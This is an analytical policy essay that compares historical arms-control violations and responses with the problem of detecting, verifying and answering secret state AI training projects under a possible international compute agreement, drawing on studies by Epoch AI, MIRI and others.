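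Retaliating in kind did little to end the cheating. In 1986 the United States stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty, in response to a range of Soviet violations. Koch and colleagues find only a loose connection between that decision and the radar. In 2018 the Trump administration decided to develop a nuclear-armed missile for use at sea, partly in response to Russia's 9M729 missile, but Russia kept the 9M729.

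Threats of force achieved the most in the shortest time. They got Syria to hand over its declared stockpile, and pushed Iraq to destroy weapons in 1991 and readmit inspectors in 2002. Koch and colleagues report that Britain and France had most success with Weimar Germany when they jointly threatened to occupy territory or prolong an occupation. Using force was less effective than threatening it. Koch and colleagues judge that the American and British air strikes of 1998 reduced Iraq's cooperation. The 2003 invasion settled the question of Iraq's weapons, but it did enormous harm and came after the weapons were gone. No one could sensibly threaten the Soviet Union or Russia in this way.

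In Syria, a change of government exposed more of the cheating than any other remedy did. A change of government also led to the first public admission of the Soviet program, but Yeltsin's promises didn't bind the military or his successor. In Germany, Hitler's new government expanded the secret rearmament that Weimar officers had begun and renounced the disarmament clauses in 1935, and Britain and France only protested. Other states also can't count on a change of government unless they are willing to fight for one.

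### Deciding to stop and carrying it out

Much of the disagreement between the managerial and enforcement schools comes from failing to separate getting leaders to decide to stop from helping them do it. Leaders who have decided to stop need money, equipment, trained staff and a way to prove what they have done. Managerial tools supply these, and have worked reasonably well in post-Assad Syria and the former civilian laboratories of the Soviet program. Threats would add little, and might frighten officials into hiding what they know, as happened in Iraq.

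Help doesn't change the minds of leaders who still want the weapon. Outsiders changed what such leaders did in four of the six cases: Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1994, Syria in 2013 and the Soviet Union over the radar. Each time, the outsiders controlled something the leaders wanted or feared, and could say what the leaders had to do to satisfy them. Outsiders had little to offer or withhold over the 9M729 missile, and they chose not to try over the Soviet biological weapons.

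Even these successes mostly covered what outsiders already knew about. Syria surrendered the chemicals it declared but kept other munitions. North Korea froze the plants that were under surveillance but worked on enrichment. Iraq was a partial exception. It destroyed undeclared weapons, fearing inspectors would find them, but kept its biological program until the evidence became too strong to deny. Pressure therefore depends on detection, because no government can demand the surrender of a bomb depot it doesn't know about. The US and British governments could demand that Gorbachev close certain laboratories because the directors of those laboratories had defected.

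A government can also move from one group to the other without telling anyone. By 1996 Saddam had very little left to hide, but his record and his officials' continued lies made it look as if he had not decided to disarm. The United States kept treating him that way, and offered none of the help or credible sanctions relief that might have made disarmament easier to prove.

### What six cases cannot show

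The six cases include no violation that went undetected and no government that considered cheating and decided against it. Koch and colleagues' claim that deterrence failed in every case therefore follows from how they chose the cases.

Several possible causes were also present at once. Iraq faced defeat, an embargo, inspectors and the threat of renewed bombing within the same few months. The United States applied linkage to the Soviet Union just as Gorbachev was changing Soviet foreign policy for his own reasons. There are more remedies than cases, and no two cases differ in only one respect, so several explanations will always fit.

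The cases are also not independent of one another. Three of them involve Moscow. The IAEA searched harder in North Korea because of what it had missed in Iraq, and American claims about the 9M729 met more doubt because of the mistaken claims about Iraq. The comparative studies draw on much the same few countries. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) studies North Korea, Iran, South Africa and Libya, all of which also appear in the debate over how often sanctions succeed. Two studies may therefore agree because they cover the same cases.

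## Could a state hide banned AI development? Evidence from technical studies

Advanced AI partly resembles both the Siberian radar, which satellites could photograph, and the Soviet laboratories, which were hard to tell from civilian ones. Companies build the largest systems in enormous data centers, but a finished system is a set of computer files that can be copied. No treaty yet limits AI development as the proposals below would, so there is no record of cheating to study. Researchers instead use data on chips, buildings and electricity to estimate what outsiders could detect.

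Coe and Vaynman's cheating condition depends on several quantities that nobody has measured for AI, including the value of a secret system and how quickly a hidden project would succeed. The cost of a hidden project is easier to estimate. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's inventory of the largest AI data centers, updated in September 2026, gives that site's capital cost as $9.0 billion. The site has as much computing power as 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. At about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, 10,000 of them would cost roughly $450 million. A hidden site might cost more, but a major military power could afford it.

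### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could ban large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. Proposals usually define "large" by the number of arithmetic operations. An outside observer can see the building and its power supply, but a data center used to train a banned model may look the same as one used to answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors need evidence from inside, such as network traffic, power readings or records of what the chips computed.

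Limits on data centers themselves are easier to check. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images, and can tell when land was cleared and roofs were finished. It is harder to tell who uses a building. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it".

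Limits on chips would be easier to enforce because the supply chain has few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Chips already sold are harder to find, because the sales record may not show where they are now.

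Outsiders can't see a model's dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Inspectors can test a model that its owner hands over, but not one they don't know about. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can be copied. Further training can also give a permitted model new abilities, so one proposal sets a separate, lower limit for training that modifies an existing model.

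Using AI to automate AI research may be the hardest activity to observe. It can run on permitted hardware, and its main product may be a better algorithm, which requires no new buildings. The people involved are the best source of evidence. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate its research in secret, points out that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know, and that foreign intelligence services might discover the work anyway.

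Most proposals rely on hardware because it is easier to observe than the other things they might limit. A state could therefore follow every rule on chips and data centers and still develop a capability the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Checking declared data centers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., July 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for checking what a state declares. Some use security features built into the chips, some use separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared computation and compare the results, much as the IAEA checked North Korea's declaration against the samples it collected.

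The layers matter because a cheat must get past all of them. In a hypothetical system of six layers, each with a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation within a year, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, if the layers are fully independent. If they all share the same weakness, the chance stays at 20 percent. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether they share weaknesses. Baker and colleagues include open research problems in their plan, so engineers would still have to finish the system, and nobody has measured its detection rate.

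*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers several possible agreements and how states might check compliance with each. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose staff contributed, the report uses pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. This is a sensible way to study a determined cheat, but the conclusions are still reasoned judgments about verification systems that no state has used.

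Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight such proposals and found that they focus more on stopping violations inside monitored facilities than on finding undeclared ones. They expect monitoring to work at known sites, partly because inspectors could cut the power if they remained unsure. But they did not model how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the main difficulty in a treaty between rivals.

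### Finding undeclared data centers

Epoch AI's public inventories come closest to measuring how much computing power is visible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities that house only 15 percent. These figures are estimates based on public records and images. A full search could locate more than 15 percent, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no inspectors or secret intelligence.

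Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is a judgment, and it assumes that hidden facilities don't contain chips with known owners, although a government that wanted to cheat might use such chips.

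Satellite detection gets much worse as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This measurement comes from a single test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

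They explain the drop by looking at how data centers get rid of heat:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer can see | Data centers of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
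| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate by two other researchers, which probably missed some company data centers and some Chinese ones. The middle figure is only a range inferred from the other two.

Large numbers of innocent sites also create false alarms. If a method wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sites in the middle row, it would produce between 13 and 300 false leads. Electricity records help because most offices use less power at night, while data centers don't. But cryptocurrency mines also use steady power, and US officials have counted 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would have to rule these out by other means.

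Finding a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a photograph. Epoch AI says it may overlook sites below 100 megawatts because no news report or database mentions them, and that together these sites could have a significant amount of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining satellite images with other methods.

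Deliberate hiding makes all of these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers couldn't fully rule out a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They don't estimate the probability of detection per year, which Coe and Vaynman's condition requires.

Trade records can supply evidence that satellites miss. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. Outsiders can therefore trace smuggled chips, but these chips had already arrived, and we can't tell from these cases what share of such shipments C4ADS found.

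### How long a secret project could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made one of the few numerical estimates of how much computing power a state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centers that both can monitor. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by a member of the group, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that the United States later detects the project.

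The range is an 80 percent interval, so the forecasters saw a one in five chance that the result would fall outside it. They assumed that China would start preparing a year before the agreement and that both governments would carry out their plans competently. The estimate is a judgment, and the post says that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would search for existing chips. They would find the biggest data centers by their size and trace other chips through manufacturers' sales records. The group expects this to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent to an owner using public information, so the estimate depends heavily on companies and governments handing over accurate private records.

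The blog post also reports the group's calculation that a hidden project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation doesn't estimate how long the project would stay hidden. The Soviet biological program and Iraq's nuclear program each stayed hidden for about a decade or longer, so a state might hide an AI project for most of the time it needed.

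The group argues that a small stock of chips would limit a secret project even if its scientists learned about new algorithms from abroad. A commenter on the follow-up post objected that 1.5 million H100s could perform at least 1.5 million times as many operations per second as he assumed a human brain does. On this view, the hidden project might already have enough hardware and lack only a good algorithm, which its scientists could discover themselves. A member of the group replied that the scenario is meant to prevent this by strictly limiting research on algorithms while allowing the amount of monitored computing power to grow. Satellite images can't show whether hardware or ideas would hold back a secret project.

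In the discussion of the follow-up post, a member of the group also argued that secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began well into a period of rapid, AI-driven progress. A hidden project would then start with more capable tools.

### Less hardware and less time to respond

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training runs above a fixed limit, which is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The limit strongly affects how easily observers could detect a violation. The following times assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the chips run without interruption, so real runs would take longer.

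| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

A state trying to break the highest limit within a few months would need a data center large enough for satellites to find, but it could break the lowest limit in less than two weeks at a site that satellites might miss. In a declared data center, a banned run could finish between two monthly inspections, so the proposals call for continuous monitoring. An undeclared site can be discovered for as long as the building exists, but finding it after the run has finished can't undo the run, since the weights may already be elsewhere.

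A government could choose a high limit that is easy to check, but the computing power needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and smaller facilities under the agreement. Chips also improve. The Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI projects about 2,300 per megawatt for 2028. If that projection is right, a 10-megawatt data center in 2028 would hold nearly three times as much computing power as one with Omaha's current density, but would be no easier to see by satellite.

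Astral Codex Ten concludes that agreements between governments that don't trust each other would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten more cautiously expect inspectors to be able to control new chips for longer than they can find hidden ones, because few companies make chips. Neither gives a date, and the timing depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain.

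The speed of AI progress also affects how long governments have to respond to a violation. A government that finds a suspicious building must investigate, convince its allies and agree on a penalty. The six years that the United States spent responding to the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm because the radar was unfinished, but governments might not have that long to deal with a secret AI project.

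### Inspections and secrets

The transparency–security trade-off is hard to manage in AI data centers, because the same chips can hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and a government's military software. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work of Harack and colleagues, says that ideally one side could confirm that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets secure. It compares the difficulty to checking state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola.

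Engineers are trying to design checks that answer inspectors' questions without showing them the underlying material. One method would prove which computations a company ran without revealing the model or its data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The INF Treaty's sensor at a Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle. Both sides of an AI agreement would have to trust the verification tools, which could contain a hidden flaw or a way to spy.

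The simplest check, confirming that a chip has no power, is also one of the least revealing because inspectors don't learn what the chip was used for. This check works for a ban on certain chips or a complete halt, but it is an expensive way to enforce an agreement that allows most AI work to continue.

Military computers would be the hardest to include in an agreement. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyzes thousands of documents that the Chinese military published when buying AI products, and reports that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Such documents are useful evidence, but an army can choose what to publish. A government could do banned work in military data centers if an agreement exempted them, but inspecting them might reveal intelligence systems or weapons. A register of every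 data center would also give a rival a list of targets in a war.

The methods that need the least cooperation are the worst at detecting small sites. Any country with satellites can photograph a rival's buildings, but it needs the rival's permission to fly aircraft over them and the cooperation of the rival's utilities to get electricity records. A government that refused this access might be hiding a banned project or protecting its military, just as Iraq's obstruction had more than one possible explanation.

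### Comparing AI with biology

AI is easier to monitor than biology in one important respect, because chips don't reproduce. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample, but a hidden data center can't make its own chips. If governments controlled every new chip, inspectors would only need to find those that existed when the agreement began. A secret project would then fall behind as the monitored stock grew. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips.

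Size also makes banned AI development easier to detect, at least for now. Training the largest AI models takes buildings that researchers can find using public photographs, whereas a biological weapons program might hardly need a factory. An AI agreement could provide for inspectors from the start, which the BWC did not.

But a ban on AI would need repeated updating, because the computing power needed to build a given AI system keeps shrinking, whereas the anthrax that the Soviet Union made in the 1970s would be about as deadly today. A government could also steal a dangerous model's weights instead of training its own. And AI development lacks some of the physical evidence that exposed other programs, such as the preserved tissue at Sverdlovsk or the plutonium traces at Yongbyon. Much of the evidence of a training run would be in records that the violator could delete.

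People who work on a secret weapons or AI program can reveal it, but even the huge Soviet biological weapons program had no senior defector until 1989. An AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI systems did much of the research, so it would have fewer potential defectors.

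## Proposals for answering a deliberate breach of an AI agreement

As of late 2026, no treaty forbids secret AI projects, so outsiders who discovered one would have no agreed way to respond. Most existing promises about advanced AI are voluntary. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a White House accord in which, according to the Associated Press, they agreed to police themselves. No court can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it regulates companies that do business in Europe and contains no promises between rival powers.

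In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These are tools for managing risk. A warning channel helps two governments that both want to avoid an accident, but a government that is hiding a project has no reason to use it.

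Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency said only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account defines a major military action, so it would be hard to prove that either side had broken the understanding, which also puts no limit on developing AI. At the summit of Pacific leaders that day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

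### Who would judge a breach

Researchers have drafted agreements that go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full treaty text with clauses on non-compliance. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building.

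Any member could accuse another of a breach. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the CWC allows. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the complaint would go to an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the accused government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

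The consensus rule would let Washington and Beijing each block an inspection of its own sites. Under the CWC, by contrast, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member take Protective Actions without a vote if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. In practice each great power would rely on its own intelligence to judge the other, as the United States did with the Soviet radar and the Russian missile.

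Under one definition in the draft, members must assume that a developer who trains an AI system above the limits without permission was trying to create superintelligence. They therefore do not have to prove what a government's leaders knew, which has been the hardest thing to establish in the historical cases. But the definition also treats a careless company like a state with a secret program.

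*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) builds on the nuclear model, in which the IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, and suggests adding penalties that work through the hardware. Chips would need a renewable license to operate, and the authorities could revoke it or make the chips shut themselves down. These penalties could take effect quickly once someone decided to apply them. But the United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, so under the nuclear model neither would have much to fear from a formal ruling.

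*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or organization more closely. It could then use more intrusive methods, such as reading the code that the chips ran, and in an extreme case demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Members could also impose partial penalties on ambiguous evidence, to deter a state from committing many small violations that are hard to prove. Because the study concentrates on technical checks, it does not specify who would make these decisions or by when.

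The researchers interviewed specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning and AI policy for that study. They asked which verification methods looked promising and what the study's framework had missed. Such interviews can expose weak sensors and tests, but they can't show how governments would behave once a test had detected a possible breach.

Several other studies of AI agreements do not discuss how to respond to a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts enforcement outside its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include challenge inspections and four include switches for remotely disabling chips, but they assess only whether the technology would work. These studies therefore give less attention to Iklé's 1961 question of what happens after detection than to detection itself.

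### The case for consultation

An AI agreement would probably produce more accidental breaches than a ban on nuclear weapons does, partly because its limits would keep changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to fall to about 10²³ within two years to keep out the same systems. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in urgent cases, but the Executive Council must approve any change that lasts longer than thirty days. So a company could start a lawful training run and learn a week later that it was breaking the rules.

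The agreement would also cover a very large number of owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers with at least 100 H100-equivalents. If 1 percent of them made a mistake in their declarations each year, governments would have 100 to 300 errors to sort out. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so governments would have to settle nearly all of these cases by asking questions.

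Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a member that discovers a banned training run in its own territory must report and stop it, but may resume it with approval. The chance to resume gives an honest government a reason to come forward. Each member must also set up an agency that keeps track of AI researchers and punishes those who do banned work. Poorer members would probably need money and training to do this, much as Syria's new government needs help to find its predecessor's weapons.

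### The case for enforcement

Consultation works badly if the violator can finish first. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, which is less time than the MIRI draft gives a government just to acknowledge a complaint. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even certain detection doesn't deter a state that may succeed before its rival can react. The possible gain is also large. Scher and colleagues argue that a controllable superintelligence could give its owner unrivaled economic and military power.

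But a model can cross the limit without having dangerous capabilities. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit, and is already in public use. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. A low limit gives other governments more time to respond before a violation becomes a catastrophe. It also catches more harmless projects, so the limit determines how often members would need to consult and how urgently they would need to act.

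It is uncertain what consequences a great power would fear if it cheated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries in which no member can switch off another's chips. He expects members to face only minor material penalties and to comply mainly to protect their reputations. He thinks reputation is worth more if countries still gain from trading with each other once some of them have advanced AI, but he is unsure they will. The historical record gives little reason to rely on reputation, since concern for its reputation didn't make Russia give up its banned missile.

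### One unexplained data center, day by day

Suppose one member's satellite analysts notice large cooling units on an undeclared building in another member state, other than the United States or China. The units could cool about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the building uses as much power at night as by day. It might be a cryptocurrency mine, a company's unregistered data center, a military computer or a site for banned training.

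The table follows the MIRI draft and compares it with an agency that moves as fast as the IAEA did in 1993 after it formally asked to inspect two North Korean sites. The last column shows how many operations the site could have performed since the complaint if its chips never stopped.

| Day | MIRI draft | An agency at the IAEA's pace in 1993 | Operations since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member complains | The agency requests an inspection | 0 |
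| 2 | The accused government has acknowledged the complaint | | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | It has given its explanation | | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | Inspectors enter, if the Council approved at once | | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | | The agency's board calls for access | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 51 | | The board finds a violation and reports it to the Security Council | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| About 90 | | The Security Council calls on the state to comply | 8 × 10²⁵ |

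The MIRI draft is much faster on paper, but its articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the Executive Council's vote. If Washington and Beijing argued for a month, the inspectors' arrival would be delayed by a month. Once the Council has approved the visit, officials from other members may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove the chips. They may not do this during the first five days.

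On day 5 the accused government says that the building is a private cryptocurrency mine. Outsiders can't rule this out from power records. If inspectors find a mine on day 6, the case ends within a week. If they find a company's unregistered AI chips, the government can move the chips to a monitored building and fine the owner. Its willingness to do so is some evidence that it hadn't known about the chips.

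The hard case is a government that refuses inspection, perhaps by saying on day 6 that the building belongs to its intelligence service. Outsiders would then struggle to interpret the refusal, as they did with Iraq's. Under the MIRI draft, members could turn to sanctions, but the state might respond by announcing that it was leaving the agreement, as North Korea did with the NPT in 1993, a month after the inspection request.

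How much the state gains by leaving depends on the withdrawal clause. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took about four months, and members would need that long to keep ahead of an outsider that started building. This reasoning doesn't fit a state that already has a hidden site, where 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ operations in four months, a hundred times the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues instead require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. A state that has just refused inspectors would probably refuse this too, and the draft then relies on Protective Actions, which still apply to former members.

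If the building were in China or the United States, the procedure would stop on day 5, because the accused government could veto the inspection. Other members couldn't credibly threaten air strikes on a nuclear power either. They could withhold something it wanted, as Washington did over the Soviet radar, but existing disputes have used up some of this leverage. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington can't impose that restriction again as a penalty for cheating, though it could offer to relax it in return for compliance.

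A mixed design could improve on both columns of the table by starting with the precautionary shutdown from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. On day 0, members would ask the government to cut power to the building until inspectors had visited. At the study's price of $2 an hour to rent an H100, switching off 10,000 for six days would cost about $2.9 million, which members could agree in advance to repay if the site proved innocent. The shutdown would stop the last column of the table from growing, and refusing such a cheap request would give others better reason for suspicion than refusing to show military computers.

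Such a design would also need the chemical treaty's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. If the government still refused entry, an agreed penalty, such as a halt to chip imports, could begin on a fixed day without another vote. Governments may resist automatic penalties because they want to decide for themselves whether to punish an ally. Members of earlier treaties have often let small or friendly violators off, and an automatic penalty may only discourage governments from making accusations.

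### Acting on a false alarm

Satellite evidence alone would be a poor reason to use force. The 2023 estimate counts between 335 and 1,325 data centers at least as large as the one in the scenario. Suppose one of them is a secret training site, and a detection method flags 90 percent of such sites and 1 percent of innocent ones. It would also flag between 3 and 13 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have only a 6 to 21 percent chance of being the secret one. The rates are invented, but the result is similar whenever violations are rare and innocent sites are common. An inspection that can distinguish a mine from a training site is therefore worth several days' delay.

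The MIRI draft tries to prevent misuse of Protective Actions. A state that takes them must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use them to change a government or take territory. But no one outside that state would check its evidence before it acted. American intelligence agencies sincerely but mistakenly believed in 2002 that Iraq had illicit weapons, and the draft's test of "credible evidence" might not have stopped the United States from acting on that belief.

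Scher and colleagues cite the American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998 as a precedent, but acknowledge that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it works. The inspectors left Iraq before the bombing and stayed out for almost four years, which made the later false alarm about Iraqi weapons more likely.

Members might also worry about who would see the inspectors' findings. The draft tells inspectors to pass on only what matters for compliance, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. A smaller state that opened its data centers would be trusting two foreign intelligence services with the results. It might refuse inspections for that reason alone, and the refusal could raise suspicions that lead to a false alarm.

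### Where the comparison with arms control is weak

Governments run nuclear weapons programs, but private companies build most advanced AI. A company might break an agreement without its government's knowledge, so a banned training run would be weaker evidence about the leaders' intentions than a hidden bomb factory. Scher and colleagues would make each state responsible for everyone in its territory. The government would then have to fix the problem, but others still wouldn't know whether it had meant to cheat. What it does after learning of the breach is better evidence. Even that can mislead, because a state could run a secret project through a company and let the company take the blame if others found out. The Soviet Union similarly used a nominally civilian organization to hide its biological weapons.

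AI also has far more civilian uses than anthrax or sarin. Finke compares an AI agreement to both weapons treaties and environmental ones, because it would limit a catastrophic risk but might also make its members poorer. Switching off a country's AI chips as a penalty could stop software that hospitals and banks rely on, so governments would hesitate to do it. But these civilian uses also let governments offer access to AI as a reason to join. The NPT promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A member that depended on such access would risk losing it by cheating.

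The biggest difference from arms control treaties is that governments haven't agreed on what to ban in AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes delaying human-level AI until the international community is confident that it can control such systems. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, and Finke expects members to raise the limits gradually as the risks decline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but didn't open a treaty with an inspectorate for signature until 1993. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged approach for AI too, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later.
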